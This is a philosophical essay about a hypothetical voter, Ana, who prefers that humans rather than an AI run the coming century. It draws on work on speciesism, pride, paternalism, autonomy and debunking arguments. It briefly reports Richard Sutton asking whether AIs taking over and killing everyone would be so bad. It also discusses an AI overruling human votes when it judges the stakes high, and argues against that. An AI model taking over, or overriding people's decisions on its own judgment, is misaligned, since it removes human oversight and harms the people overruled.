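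Toward the end of the essay, Williams imagines aliens who come to Earth. They are kind, reasonable and quite good-looking, and they have far more experience than we have of running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence, or too much assertiveness on behalf of one's species, makes a society unstable, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and, as far as necessary, of some of our other peculiarities. Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters, with the resisters organizing under a slogan such as "Defend humanity" and appealing to loyalty to their species, or identity with it. He says we already use this ethical idea all the time, but never need to spell it out because no other creature on Earth could make the same appeal for its own kind.

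The collaborators might answer with principles that any rational being could accept, human or alien. Williams points out that such principles may not tell two species how to live together, in which case it might be best to sign a non-aggression pact and keep well apart. If we do live together, the shared principles may not require the aliens even to tolerate our prejudices. On these assumptions, the collaborators would then be right. But Williams thinks they may have to go further. The aliens, knowing our history, might conclude that we can't be reformed and that this part of the universe won't improve until someone removes us. He doesn't claim that wise and benevolent aliens would think this, or that the collaborators would have to agree, but he says that if the collaborators hesitated, they couldn't be sure, by their own standards, that their reluctance wasn't another self-serving prejudice.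 At that point, he thinks, the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

Peter Singer, the best-known critic of speciesism, answered Williams that he was on the side that does what is right. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) quotes the reply while defending Williams. Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would find no alternative to removing us. But if that were so, he says, we should resist the tribal instinct to stand by our own species, just as we should resist it with race or country. The AI researcher Richard Sutton has taken a similar line about AI. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* (If Anyone Builds It) quotes him imagining that AIs take over and kill everyone, and asking whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life.

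Singer also disputes Williams's attack on the ideal observer, an imaginary being who knows of all suffering and cares about it equally. Williams argues that anyone who really took on that much suffering and acted on it would want to destroy the planet. Singer objects that his own theory counts pleasure as well as suffering, so only an extreme pessimist would expect this result. Grau replies that an observer who actually felt all the world's pain would be too tormented for its pleasures to console it much. Grau may be right about the observer, but Singer could drop the observer and keep the rule that everyone's interests count equally.

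Ana's situation is milder than the one Williams describes. Her AI would accept a refusal, and it doesn't propose to change anyone's culture or character. Williams helps her by showing that she can prefer human decisions without believing that human beings are the summit of creation, but he doesn't show that she should. He allows that people can argue about the merits of group loyalty, and he mentions the lies and violence that often accompany it. Loyalty to human beings also doesn't settle how she should vote, because the patients are human too, and those who want to accept the AI's offer could use the slogan "Defend humanity" with as much right as she could.

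Williams also partly disagrees with the philosophers who think reasons hold whatever we care about. As Grau explains, he believed that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach it by sound deliberation from her existing motivations, which include her loyalties and commitments. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that, on this view, a parent who didn't care about his child would have no reason to care. Grau answers that reflection and imagination might well bring such a parent to care, and that when they could, he already has a reason. He adds that even if some reasons don't depend on our motivations, a reason to care about humanity might be one of them. On Williams's view, then, Ana's loyalty can give her a reason, but someone who could never come to share that loyalty would have no reason of that kind to vote with her.

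### Is pride a defect?

Singer's talk of tribal instincts suggests that Ana's loyalty is really just pride. But Aristotle admired the person who thinks himself worthy of great things and is, so she may not need to be embarrassed by it. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume said that a person of honor needs a hearty pride that is well founded and that he is polite enough to hide.

Pride can be well or badly founded because it involves beliefs. Watson remarks in a footnote that most emotions differ from appetites in this way, and suggests that this may be why Plato gave the soul a third, partly rational part. A man who is proud of a painting is mistaken if it's ugly or if someone else painted it, but being hungry doesn't involve a belief that could be mistaken. In *Pride, Shame, and Guilt* (1985), the philosopher Gabriele Taylor describes a proud person as someone who believes that a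 good thing belongs to her in some way and that it adds to her worth. So her pride is well founded only if the thing is good and is hers in the relevant way. Hume illustrates the second condition with a feast. All the guests may enjoy it, but only the host is entitled to be proud of it, though guests sometimes boast of having been there.

A surgeon who is proud of a difficult operation is like the host. Someone who is proud of belonging to a species that invented surgery is more like the guest. Pride in membership isn't always silly. A woman may be proud of how her town treats strangers, and if she pays its taxes and attends its meetings, she has a small share in what it does. But nobody has to do anything to be human. Hume also noticed that we are rarely proud of what everyone has, so pride in being human seems to need an outsider for comparison. For most of history, we have compared ourselves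 with animals. Comparison with an AI that plans better than we do may hurt because it is unflattering.

Nobody can yet be proud of what people will do in the next century, because they haven't done it. Ana could be proud of past achievements such as ending smallpox, but those will still be human achievements whoever plans the future, so the AI's offer wouldn't threaten that pride. The offer does hurt, though, and her wish grows when someone calls people obsolete, so her pride seems to be mainly about humanity's present rank. That is pride in membership, which gives her a poor reason to refuse the medicine.

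However, Ana may have come to want something better than she started with. A student who refuses to let someone else write her thesis has nothing to be proud of yet, but she wants to be able to take proper pride in it later. If the AI directs the century, people may enjoy the results but will have as little right to be proud of them as Hume's guests had. Ana could want human beings to do things that deserve pride, which is closer to ambition than to vanity.

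Her conduct would help to show which of these she wants. If she wants people to earn their pride, she will care how well they do and be ashamed when a commission settles a border stupidly, and she might join one herself. If she mainly wants to protect humanity's rank, she will be content as long as human beings hold the offices, and she probably won't take part. Even in its better form, pride can't be the whole reason for her wish. The student's thesis has to be worth writing for some reason besides her future pride in it, and people's work on the century likewise has to be worth doing for its own sake or for someone's benefit.

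### Reasons in alignment research

Methods that align AI with people's preferences tend to miss the reasons behind those preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, so an AI that learns only the preferences doesn't learn why people hold them. They also criticize relying on expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, because it covers how to pursue preferences consistently but not which preferences are acceptable.

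*Full-Stack Alignment*, which has some of the same authors, gives the example of someone who puts her career before her relationships. That ranking looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure, just as no one can tell Ana's motive from her vote alone.

According to the paper, meta-preferences don't solve this problem. Anyone who uses them, or tries to correct preferences for bias or ignorance, has to decide what counts as a distortion and what counts as full information. The authors argue that a theory of preferences can't answer these questions, so the answers have to come from some view about what makes a life go well or a choice authentic. Armstrong's hand-picked rules partly support this. The authors also object that such corrections can remove bad preferences but leave unexplained what is good about those that remain.

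They propose instead what they call thick models of value. These would represent what people value together with their reasons for valuing it, and would distinguish values from passing fads, tastes and addictions. They compare such a model to a grammar, which limits what can count as a sentence but leaves people to decide what to say.

We can only infer what either paper would have an AI do about Ana. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that suit their roles and that the people concerned have negotiated and agreed on. They would rather have many systems with different roles than one powerful system aligned with humanity as a whole. The offer assumes a role that nobody has agreed to give the AI, so they would probably object to it before considering Ana's motives. In the negotiation over that role, Ana would need arguments that others could take seriously. "It would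 hurt my pride" might not be one, but "people should learn to settle their own borders" could be. Her personal AI assistant would follow a different standard, that of a good assistant, and might help her make her case.

An AI designed along the lines of *Full-Stack Alignment* would presumably begin by asking Ana what she cares about. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant works out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. With Ana, the AI might find that she cares about people making decisions together, and look for an arrangement that protects this while it handles the diseases. But if it found that she mainly wanted humanity to keep its rank, it might classify her wish with fads and addictions. Her endorsement could still count as evidence, because *Full-Stack Alignment* distinguishes changes of values that people would endorse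 on reflection from changes due to pressure or manipulation. It could hardly turn a craving for status into a value, though, if the AI's model of values already excluded such cravings.

### Who judges what is worth wanting?

Frankfurt would say this inquiry starts in the wrong place, because Ana's caring is enough to make human authorship important to her. He could ask her critics why health and peace matter, much as Williams asks the critics of human prejudice why rationality matters. He could expect her critics to answer in the end that people care about health and peace.

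Wolf's admirers can reply that JoJo cares about his prisons, so if caring were enough, he would be overlooking nothing. Frankfurt can accept that the prisons are important *to JoJo* and add that the rest of us care about stopping him. Frankfurt's opponents will feel that this leaves out the main point, that JoJo is wrong. Examples are unlikely to settle the dispute, because each side can describe them in its own terms. For an AI, the difference between the two views matters most when someone firmly endorses a wish but can give no reasons for it. Ana can give reasons for hers, even if some are weak.

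A more practical objection is that an AI that honored only worthwhile values would have to judge which ones are worthwhile. Suppose it considers Ana's reasons, finds them good, and withdraws its offer. Human beings would then run the century because an AI had approved, which isn't what Ana wanted, and the AI might change its mind. They would be in much the same position as Williams's humans, whose kindly managers decide which of their peculiarities they may keep.

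The AI could also judge badly, and JoJo's case shows why it might not notice. He can't correct his values by reflecting on them, because he uses the same values when he reflects. An AI whose makers trained it with a mistaken idea of what matters could have the same problem, and could endorse its standards as wholeheartedly as he endorses his. The comparison with grammar offers limited reassurance. An AI that applied a rule that no kind of pride is a value would decide Ana's case before hearing from her, even though she might be able to explain which kind of pride she has and why it is worth having.

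An AI should make some judgments of this kind, since otherwise it would fetch the unwilling addict his drug. But it can judge a reason without enforcing its judgment. It could tell Ana that humanity's rank seems to it a poor reason for letting people die, and that the chance to do something worth being proud of seems a better one. It could then leave the decision to her and everyone else. That would restore some of endorsement's importance, because people judge reasons for themselves by reflecting on them.

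A strict believer in good reasons can't accept this, because people may decide badly. If he thinks human authorship is worth having, he must think it worth having even for those who don't want it. Suppose a neighbor of Ana's had disowned his pride and wanted to let AI make the century's decisions. He would then have to help make them, because an AI thought it was good for him.

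## The right to decide, and its limits when others bear the cost

The neighbor could tell the AI that it's his own business whether he helps decide what happens this century. He needn't show that staying out of it is good for him, or that he has examined his motives. Many philosophers think people have this kind of right over their own lives. On their view, if a decision is Ana's to make, an AI should leave it to her even if she chooses out of pride, and whether or not she approves of that pride.

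According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin wanted to explain which decisions deserve protection from interference, and their answer was the ones rooted in a person's own values and commitments. On this account, a weak-willed man who acts against his better judgment would have less protection. But the right to decide covers him too. If a patient refuses an operation out of vanity and is ashamed of it, the surgeon still may not operate.

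### Whose decision it is

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good without their consent. John Stuart Mill rejected it for adults in *On Liberty* (1859). Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* starts from Mill's principle that people may interfere with someone's liberty of action only in self-protection, which for Mill includes protecting others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* quotes one of Mill's reasons, that a man's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if it isn't the best in itself. Ana could say the same about how humankind runs a century, though Mill was writing about an individual's life.

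Seana Shiffrin defines paternalism more broadly, in a passage the philosopher Daniel Groll quotes in *Paternalism and Rights* (2018). On her account, one person treats another paternalistically when he aims to affect her or her "sphere of legitimate agency" and substitutes his judgment or agency for hers. The matter must concern her interests or be legitimately hers to control, and he must act because he thinks his judgment or agency is likely to be better. He needn't be trying to benefit her. If an AI took over Ana's savings for the sake of her heirs, on the grounds that it manages money better than she does, it would still be acting paternalistically toward her.

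Ana agrees that the AI plans better than people do, so she has little reason to complain that it thinks so too. David Enoch gives the example of a friend who asks for a loan that he will spend on something harmful. According to van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, Enoch thinks it is not wrong to correctly believe this about the friend, but it is wrong to act on the belief. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, similarly argues that paternalism insults people because it intrudes on their agency, and not that it intrudes because it insults them. On Cholbi's view, Ana would have the same complaint even if she had no pride to hurt, so the complaint is not just hurt pride, as a critic might suspect.

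Overruling Ana for her own good would be especially hard to justify. Mill would let us stop a man from crossing a damaged bridge until we know that he knows about the damage, but Ana already knows what she'd be giving up. Some people would go further and restrain anyone whose means will defeat his own ends, such as a man who jumps from a window expecting to float down. They would still leave alone a man who jumps because he thinks spontaneity is important. Ana's case is like the second man's because she disagrees with the AI about what matters rather than about what will happen.

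The right protects her neighbor too. In one of Groll's examples, doctors have warned Fatima that loud concerts are ruining her hearing, and her friend Rob hides her car keys to keep her at home. He violates her property rights. In another version, Rob hides his own keys, because Fatima was going to take his car. He has every right to his keys, but Groll thinks that he still wrongs her. Competent adults, he argues, have a right to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for their own good, unless they authorize someone else to do so. (*On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights*, a reply to Groll, argues that he has picked out the wrong right.)

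The AI's help is like Rob's car. Suppose most people accept the offer, but the AI declines to plan anything because it thinks running their own affairs would be good for them. On Groll's view, the AI would wrong the people who wanted its help, even though nobody had a claim to it.

The AI might have respectable evidence for its decision. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) reviews research on people who make decisions with AI support. Financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers and their own tasks as they relied more on such systems. Students who used an AI tool to review each other's work did significantly worse once researchers took the tool away. The paper also warns that people's values within a field can shift without their noticing. However, instead of withdrawal it recommends careful design, including clear roles for people and machines,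 warnings of likely failure and training that protects skills. An AI that directed the century could adopt similar measures so that people remained able to take the work back.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) leaves open both when an AI may resist someone's stated preferences for the sake of their long-term flourishing and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define flourishing.

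### A weight or a limit

An AI could do what Ana wants, because she wants it, and still fail to respect her right to decide. *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll 2012) shows how this can happen using two hospital patients. Bob has had a stroke and needs surgery to place a feeding tube. He understands the risks and benefits and refuses. Carl needs the same surgery and also refuses, but he is confused and believes in conspiracies involving his doctor, so someone else has to decide for him. That person may decide against the surgery because they think forcing it on Carl would do him more harm than good.

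Both men get what they want because they want it. But Carl's refusal counts only as part of what is good for him, and here it outweighs the rest. Groll calls such a will substantially decisive. Bob's refusal is structurally decisive: it excludes considerations of his good from the doctor's decision, however weighty. If the doctor added up Bob's interests and decided not to operate because his dislike of surgery outweighed the rest, she would be treating him like Carl.

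Armstrong's scheme treats everyone like Carl, because the AI weighs even the preferences a person endorses. If the decision were Ana's to make, as Bob's is his, the AI wouldn't need to know how much weight she gives to authorship.

It is also not enough for the AI's plan to match people's wishes by luck. In another of Groll's examples, Sabina pays off her friend Ernest's debts without considering whether he would want her to. He does want her to, but she has still ignored his will. An AI would likewise ignore people's will if it began directing the century unasked, even if everyone turned out to be pleased.

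Van Oosterum objects that excluding reasons in this way makes the case against paternalism too strong. He adapts an example from Richard Arneson, in which Tom, a competent adult, wants to end his life over a disappointment such as losing a pet rabbit to another adopter. Tom knows he will probably change his mind. Van Oosterum thinks we may stop him, but this would be impermissible if Tom's will excluded every appeal to his own good. If a large enough benefit can override Tom's will, his will is only one consideration to weigh against others, though an important one. Van Oosterum prefers to accept this and weigh autonomy against well-being directly. He considers setting a threshold of harm above which the exclusion no longer applies, but finds any particular threshold arbitrary.

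The example does suggest that a limit needs exceptions. But a limit with exceptions still differs from a heavy weight when the AI is very capable. If Ana's AI only gives her will a heavy weight, it must judge in every case whether the benefit of overruling her is large enough, and it estimates that benefit itself. It could nearly always find a large one, so the weight would seldom protect her. An AI that treats her will as a limit would consider overruling her only in something like an emergency. That protection may justify accepting an arbitrary threshold for exceptions.

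Even a strict limit excludes only some reasons. Joseph Raz, whose work van Oosterum draws on, imagines that Colin promises his wife to make decisions about their son's education based only on the boy's interests. The promise excludes Colin's own convenience as a reason, but not justice to other people. Bob's refusal likewise excludes appeals to Bob's own good, but if the refusal somehow left the patient in the next bed without treatment, the doctor would have to consider that.

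### A cure ten years late

Suppose AI direction would produce a cure for a fatal disease in five years and human direction would take fifteen. The disease kills 100,000 people a year, so a million people who did not share the wish for human authorship would die during the delay.

If Ana had the disease and refused the AI's cure, she would be in Bob's position. But an AI that overruled her to save these patients would be acting for their good, not hers. Mill's principle might even support overruling her, since it allows interference to prevent harm to others.

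Ana could answer that she isn't harming anybody, because she didn't give them the disease. The strength of that answer depends on what causes the delay. If the AI could make the cure but the voters forbid it, the voters are like bathers who hold back a lifeguard because they want to rescue the swimmer themselves. If the delay comes from human committees that choose worse trials and put laboratories in the wrong places, the voters are more like a town that elects its own health board when it could have hired a better one.

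The ban also isn't needed for people to author their own future, since they can decide to ask an AI for a cure. The committees are harder to give up because choosing trials and sites is part of what Ana wants people to do, so here her wish does conflict with saving patients' lives.

Her best argument may be a comparison with national independence. A country that leaves an empire may have worse hospitals for a generation, and some of the people who die as a result may have preferred the empire. Few of us conclude that the empire should have stayed for their sake. So a people's claim to govern itself seems to hold even when some who didn't want self-government die because of it. But empires took their colonies by force and ruled them largely for their own benefit, whereas Ana's AI made an offer and would accept a refusal. If an empire had done nothing wrong, it would be less obvious that the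 dissenters had no complaint.

She could also describe the million deaths as a risk. Spread evenly over eight billion people, they give each person a one in 8,000 chance of dying over the ten years. Governments impose risks for the sake of things some citizens don't care about, such as fast driving. If Ana faces the same risk as everyone else, she asks nobody to bear more than she does. But suppose the disease is hereditary and a test shows who will get it. Carriers who would fall ill before the human cure arrived would face almost certain death, while Ana would face no risk. Her right over her own life can't entitle her to give up theirs. She would herself be paternalistic if she told them that a shorter life in a self-governing world was better for them.

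Perhaps the AI could wrong the voters by overruling them and still do the right thing, like someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to help a stranger after a car accident. But if an AI will overrule a vote whenever it thinks the stakes are high enough, people are in charge only as long as it agrees with them. Its intervention might save the carriers but take away human authorship in matters that have nothing to do with the disease.

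### Ana's share and other people's lives

Even if Ana's wish is only one consideration among others, part of it may deserve no weight. As BLTC Research's *Preference* explains, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who wrote on paternalism) distinguished personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. He argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that a government that owes its citizens equal respect should not count external preferences when it adds up what people want.

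In one of Dworkin's examples, many healthy citizens are racists who want scarce medicine to go to a white patient rather than a black patient who needs it more. If the government counts their preferences, the black patient's chance of treatment depends partly on how little other people think of him. In another example, people who don't swim want the town to build a pool because they admire swimmers. Dworkin called including their preferences "double counting", because the swimmers benefit from their own preferences and again from their admirers'.

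H. L. A. Hart replied that this isn't double counting, since each person's preference counts once, and he seems right about that. The medicine example is persuasive for a different reason. A patient's claim to treatment shouldn't shrink just because other people want him to have less.

Part of Ana's wish is external, because she wants human beings to direct her neighbor's future as well as her own. If the AI excludes this part, it must also exclude the preferences of healthy people who want the cure only for the patients' sake. It would then count only the patients' wish to live and whatever part of Ana's wish concerns her own life.

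It is hard to say how much that is. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses "personal preferences based on external preferences" under a separate heading, and Ana's may be of this mixed sort. A singer might want her choir to perform a concert rather than play a recording. Her preference is about what the others do, but she can't sing her part in the concert without them. Ana may similarly want to take part in something that nobody can do alone. If she would care just as much knowing that she would die before the century began, her own part in it explains little of her wish.

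Even a strong wish for a share in authoring humanity's future has limited weight against the patients' interests. Someone who prefers the recording can skip the concert, but the neighbor can't opt out of the century he lives in. Ana needs him to participate, or at least submit, to have what she wants. The AI can count her share as a real part of how well her life goes without letting it outweigh the lives of people who never wanted to join.

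She can still offer the rest of her wish as an argument that people should govern themselves. It would be strange to exclude it from the decision, because most political convictions are about how other people should live together. But the argument's force depends on how good it is, not on how many people want the same thing.

### Could humanity endorse the wish?

Perhaps the right to decide humanity's future belongs to humanity rather than to Ana. Her defender might then say that humankind wishes to author its own future and has endorsed that wish. But Frankfurt's account, on which a desire we endorse is our own whatever caused it, concerns a single person who has the desire, has a view about it, and acts. When Ana endorses her wish and a woman in another country endorses hers, each takes a stand only on her own motives, not on humanity's.

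Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that to have attitudes of its own, a group needs something that works as beliefs about the world, something that works as aims, and the ability to act on both. A court or a company can meet these conditions through its organization, but a crowd waiting for a train can't, even if everyone in it wants the train to come.

Such a group could endorse something in nearly Frankfurt's sense. Imagine that a town council bans outside contractors, and an inquiry finds that the ban came from rivalry with the next town. The councillors debate the finding, keep the ban, and have their officials continue enforcing it. The council has then endorsed its policy knowing where it came from. If every councillor had privately reached the same conclusion but nobody had raised it at a meeting, the council would not have endorsed the ban.

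Adding up private conclusions can also produce a set of views that no sensible person would hold. List and Pettit show that majorities on connected questions can contradict one another even when each voter is consistent. Suppose that humankind divides into three equal groups, which answer three questions as follows:

| | Does our wish come from pride? | Should we drop it if it comes from pride? | Should we drop it? |
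|---|---|---|---|
| People who disown the wish | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People who think as Ana does | Yes | No | No |
| People who deny the pride | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most people accept that the wish comes from pride, most accept that it should be given up if it does, and most want to keep it. A single person who held all three views would seem inconsistent. Two thirds of humankind want to keep the wish, but only one third endorses it as Ana does. Another third keeps it because they believe its origin is respectable, and they would give it up if they agreed with her about the pride. An AI that took the two-thirds majority as humanity's endorsement of a wish that comes from pride would be wrong about half the people in that majority.

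An organized body could notice the conflict and reopen one of the questions. Its members would sometimes have to let the body adopt an answer that most of them had rejected. No body can do this for all of humanity. The United Nations represents states, and a single worldwide vote would not create a body that could later review and revise the result.

Bob himself goes without the feeding tube when he refuses surgery, whereas a majority that refuses the AI also refuses for the carriers, who dispute its authority to do so. A defender of the right to decide may say that humankind, like Bob, can refuse without reflecting on its motives, but that doesn't settle the dispute over authority. Nor would giving the majority a constitution and a council, though it would give the carriers' families a body to hold to account for the ten years' delay, since List and Pettit argue that organized groups can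 be responsible for what they do. After a mere count of votes, the families would face billions of people, nearly all of whom could truthfully say that their own vote had made no difference.

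## Whether a known origin in pride still counts against the wish

Ana's wish can't bind the carriers of the hereditary disease the way Bob's refusal binds his doctor. If her wish is only one consideration among others, we need to know how much weight it should get, and a critic will say very little, because it comes from pride. We do give some beliefs less weight because of their origin. But a wish is different from a belief, and to see whether we should treat it the same way, we need to know what goes wrong when a belief has a bad origin.

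### How an origin counts against a belief

Like Ana, Tomas wants humans to run the century, but only because he believes they would plan it better than the AI. He then notices that he has never compared the records of humans and the AI. He believes humans plan better because he enjoys belonging to the cleverest species.

*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) makes the case against such a belief with two premises. The causal premise is that something explains why the person holds the belief. The epistemic premise is that this cause is "off track", meaning it doesn't lead people toward the truth about the matter. If both are true, the belief is unjustified. Flipping a coin to decide what to believe is the plainest example, but vanity and self-interest are more common. Kahane mentions a mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much. Tomas's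 vanity would likewise have made him believe in human planners whether or not they were any good.

The causal premise is hard to establish, because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that doesn't cast doubt on relativity. Such a cause undermines a belief only if it excludes any influence that does track the truth. Kahane discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from an agonizing skin disease. Even if they did, the disease might have driven Marx to look for good reasons, and those reasons might be what kept him convinced. Kahane calls this post hoc justification, as opposed to post hoc rationalization, in which the bad influence also shapes the reasons. Tomas's vanity therefore stops mattering if he now reads the records honestly, but not if he reads only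 the chapters about machines that blundered.

Debunking a belief doesn't show that it is false, either. Yudkowsky's *The Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of the chemist Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Experiments have since confirmed the structure so thoroughly that the dream is irrelevant. When the evidence is less clear, Yudkowsky thinks we should take origins seriously, because people change their minds less often than they think. Many people who stop believing that God wrote the Bible, for example, still find it full of indispensable ethical wisdom. He advises us to be extremely suspicious of anything we still believe on the word of a source we have since rejected.

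Tomas wanted human planners only because he believed they would get better results. He will find that the AI plans better, and he should then lose the wish along with the belief, so the critic is right about him. But Ana never thought that humans would do better, so the critic must find some other mistake that came from her pride.

### What a wish could get wrong

Ana's wish may not be the kind of attitude that can be correct or incorrect, and if it isn't, learning that it came from pride can't debunk it. Schechter, in *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief*, argues that learning where an attitude came from makes it less rational when it leaves us with no good explanation of how we could have come to have a *fitting* one, which roughly means a correct one. A belief is fitting if it's true, and a fear is fitting if there is real danger. A desire for something as a means is fitting only if the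 means would work. But Ana wants human authorship for its own sake, and Schechter allows that desires of this kind may have no conditions for being fitting, as followers of David Hume believe.

Schechter himself suspects that some of these desires are irrational, such as wanting, for its own sake, to build the fourth-largest ball of twine on the East Coast and keep it in fourth place. He also imagines someone who wants to dance like a chicken, just because, and then learns that a party entertainer hypnotized him into wanting it. This discovery does seem to count against the desire. Schechter suggests that such a desire is fitting only if it is authentically due to the person or she has ratified it, and perhaps only if satisfying it wouldn't do great harm. Ana has ratified her wish. Satisfying it might harm the patients, but that would count against the wish just as much if the wish came from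 love of freedom instead of pride.

The philosopher Adam Elga goes further and holds that the source of a preference doesn't matter in itself. Pigliucci (2013), in *The problem with suspiciously formed desires*, reports a talk in which Elga gave only three good grounds for reconsidering a preference after learning its source:

1. The discovery is evidence against a claim on which the preference depends. If an assassin has made you want the glass of water on your desk, it's probably poisoned.
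2. The preference turns out not to be your real one. You like caffeinated coffee but ordered decaf this morning because of the picture on the cup.
3. The preference conflicts with others that should win. You like flashy clothes, but a jealous acquaintance has talked you into an outfit that will embarrass you, and you hate embarrassment more.

The first ground applies to Tomas but not to Ana. The second doesn't seem to apply to her either, since she has kept her wish for weeks with full knowledge of the alternatives. The third might, because her wish conflicts with her concern for the patients. But it conflicted with that concern before she knew about her pride, so the discovery adds nothing to this objection. Elga thinks we distrust suspicious sources because, in practice, they often have one of these three problems. If so, Ana's discovery was a good reason to check her wish, but it isn't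 a further objection once she has checked.

A critic who believes that some things are valuable whether or not anyone cares about them will object that Ana's wish involves the judgment that human authorship is worth having, and that her pride would have led her to this judgment whether or not it was true. This is the same argument that was made against Tomas, applied to a value instead of a fact. As Kahane points out, it works only if such independent values exist. Someone who agrees with Frankfurt that things are important only because people care about them can't object that pride led Ana away from what is really important.

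The critic who can use this argument may find that it also counts against his own values. Natural selection gave us our dislike of pain and our fear of death because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, and it would have done so whether or not pain and death were bad. Kahane considers our beliefs that pleasure is good and pain is bad among the most obvious candidates for debunking. If Ana's wish is discredited because its cause operates regardless of value, it is hard to see why the critic's concern for the patients isn't discredited too. He might answer that we have often found vanity to be misleading. But we find this out by checking vain beliefs against the facts, or vain judgments of value against other values, and natural selection helped to shape those other values too. This is little comfort to Ana, since she would lose her reasons for wanting the medicine along with her wish.

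In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) uses the same facts to argue that there are no independent values. If we had evolved more like lions, she suggests, males might often have felt called upon to kill offspring that weren't their own. She compares supposing that evolution happened to lead us to the true values to setting out for Bermuda, letting the wind and tides steer, and expecting to arrive. On an alternative view she describes, a person has a reason to do something if she would judge that she does after adjusting her judgments until they fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. On this view, Ana's wish can go wrong by not fitting with her other values. Its origin in pride isn't itself a fault, but a wish supported only by pride might not survive the adjustment.

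Queloz and Cueni (2019), in *Nietzsche as a Critic of Genealogical Debunking*, argue that Nietzsche rejected the practice of discrediting values by exposing their origins, though readers often associate him with it. They quote an 1885 note in which he writes that explaining where a value came from and criticizing it "do not coincide". He adds that people who think they do have already made the moral judgment that a thing is worth little if its origin is immoral. Ana's critic makes this judgment about pride, so he has to argue that pride is a defect, which is far from obvious.

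An origin can also count against a concept, and Queloz (2023) argues in *Debunking Concepts* that it can do so without debunking any belief. The concept of humanity as a single author may be popular because it gives everyone a share of the credit for what a few people do. Ana could check how much her wish depends on this concept by describing what she wants without using it. She would have to say who should settle the border and how, who should choose the hospital sites, and who should have a vote. If what she describes doesn't appeal to her, she was attached mostly to a flattering idea.

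### Two tests of history

Many philosophers who share Frankfurt's starting point think it matters how a person came to have her desires. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) calls Frankfurt's theory structural and contrasts it with the procedural theories of Gerald Dworkin and John Christman. To apply their tests, we need to know where Ana's pride came from. Nobody has said yet, so here are two possible histories.

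In one case, Ana grew up in a town that had built its own flood wall. Every spring her grandmother took her to see it and told her which families had carried the stones. In the other case, a political party expected to fill the ministries if humans stayed in charge. Its most successful slogan was "They'll call you proud. Be proud," and it spent years teaching schoolchildren that only a traitor would take orders from a machine.

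Christman's test is whether the person accepts how her desire developed. In his formulation, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, either she did not resist that development when she attended to it, or she would not have resisted it if she had. Christman also requires that nothing inhibited her reflection and that she is not deceiving herself. In the grandmother case, Ana passes easily, since she can picture those spring walks and be glad of them.

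In the party's case, Ana might be furious about the campaign and still want humans to run the century, just as someone may love speaking French but hate the school that beat it into her. Under Christman's first formulation, rejecting the process counts against her even though she keeps the desire. In later work he asked whether a person who reflects on a desire in light of its history would feel alienated from the desire itself, and Ana might pass that test even here.

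Either version relies on Ana seeing herself clearly. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman considers the worry that accounts like his assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Ana has more than most, but a critic will suspect her of self-deception, and she can't rule it out just by examining herself more closely.

Dworkin's early test is about the endorsement more than the desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held in 1976 that a person who identifies with her motives still lacks autonomy if other people have influenced that identification so decisively that "we are not prepared to think of it as" her own choice. The grandmother influenced Ana a good deal, but everyone gets their values from somewhere, and a child who hears about a flood wall can grow up to find the story dull. The party did worse, because it taught her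 to be proud and also prepared her answer for when somebody pointed out her pride. If Ana's weeks of thought only brought her back to the slogan, her endorsement was the party's work and she fails the test.

By 1988 Dworkin had changed his mind and instead required that a person be able to alter her preferences in light of reflection and act on them. Ana can certainly vote yes if she decides to. It's less clear, in either history, that she could make herself *want* human authorship less. Dworkin also required her reflection to be free of manipulation, coercion and the wrong kind of social conditioning. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) points out that anyone who adopts such a list has to explain which influences belong on it. The party's slogan probably does and the flood wall probably doesn't. It would be harder to classify a town's practice of taking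 its children to the wall every day and forbidding them to laugh at it.

From here on, suppose that Ana had the grandmother. She passes both tests, but they detect only interference by other people or a failure in her thinking. The critic can say that pride could influence her without either, because it was already part of her when she began to reflect.

### The deferential wife and the fox

Thomas Hill described a similar problem in *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973). His Deferential Wife wears the clothes her husband prefers and moves to whatever city suits his career. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She agrees that women are as capable as men, but she thinks a wife's proper role is to serve her family, and she is glad and even proud to do it. Hill thinks she doesn't understand or properly value her own moral standing,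 so her willingness to give way doesn't show that she has really waived her rights.

If asked to reflect on her life, she might consider whether she serves her husband well enough. She would be less likely to consider whether he deserves it, because that would seem selfish to her. The attitude she is examining influences which questions she is willing to ask. The Routledge article describes a woman much like her and suggests that she lacks the capacity to reflect critically on her higher-order values. Enoch similarly criticizes Mill for treating women's voluntary entry into polygamous marriages as settling the question. Consent is suspicious when we know the circumstances that formed it, and Enoch thinks that more enthusiastic forms of agreement, presumably including endorsement, are suspicious too.

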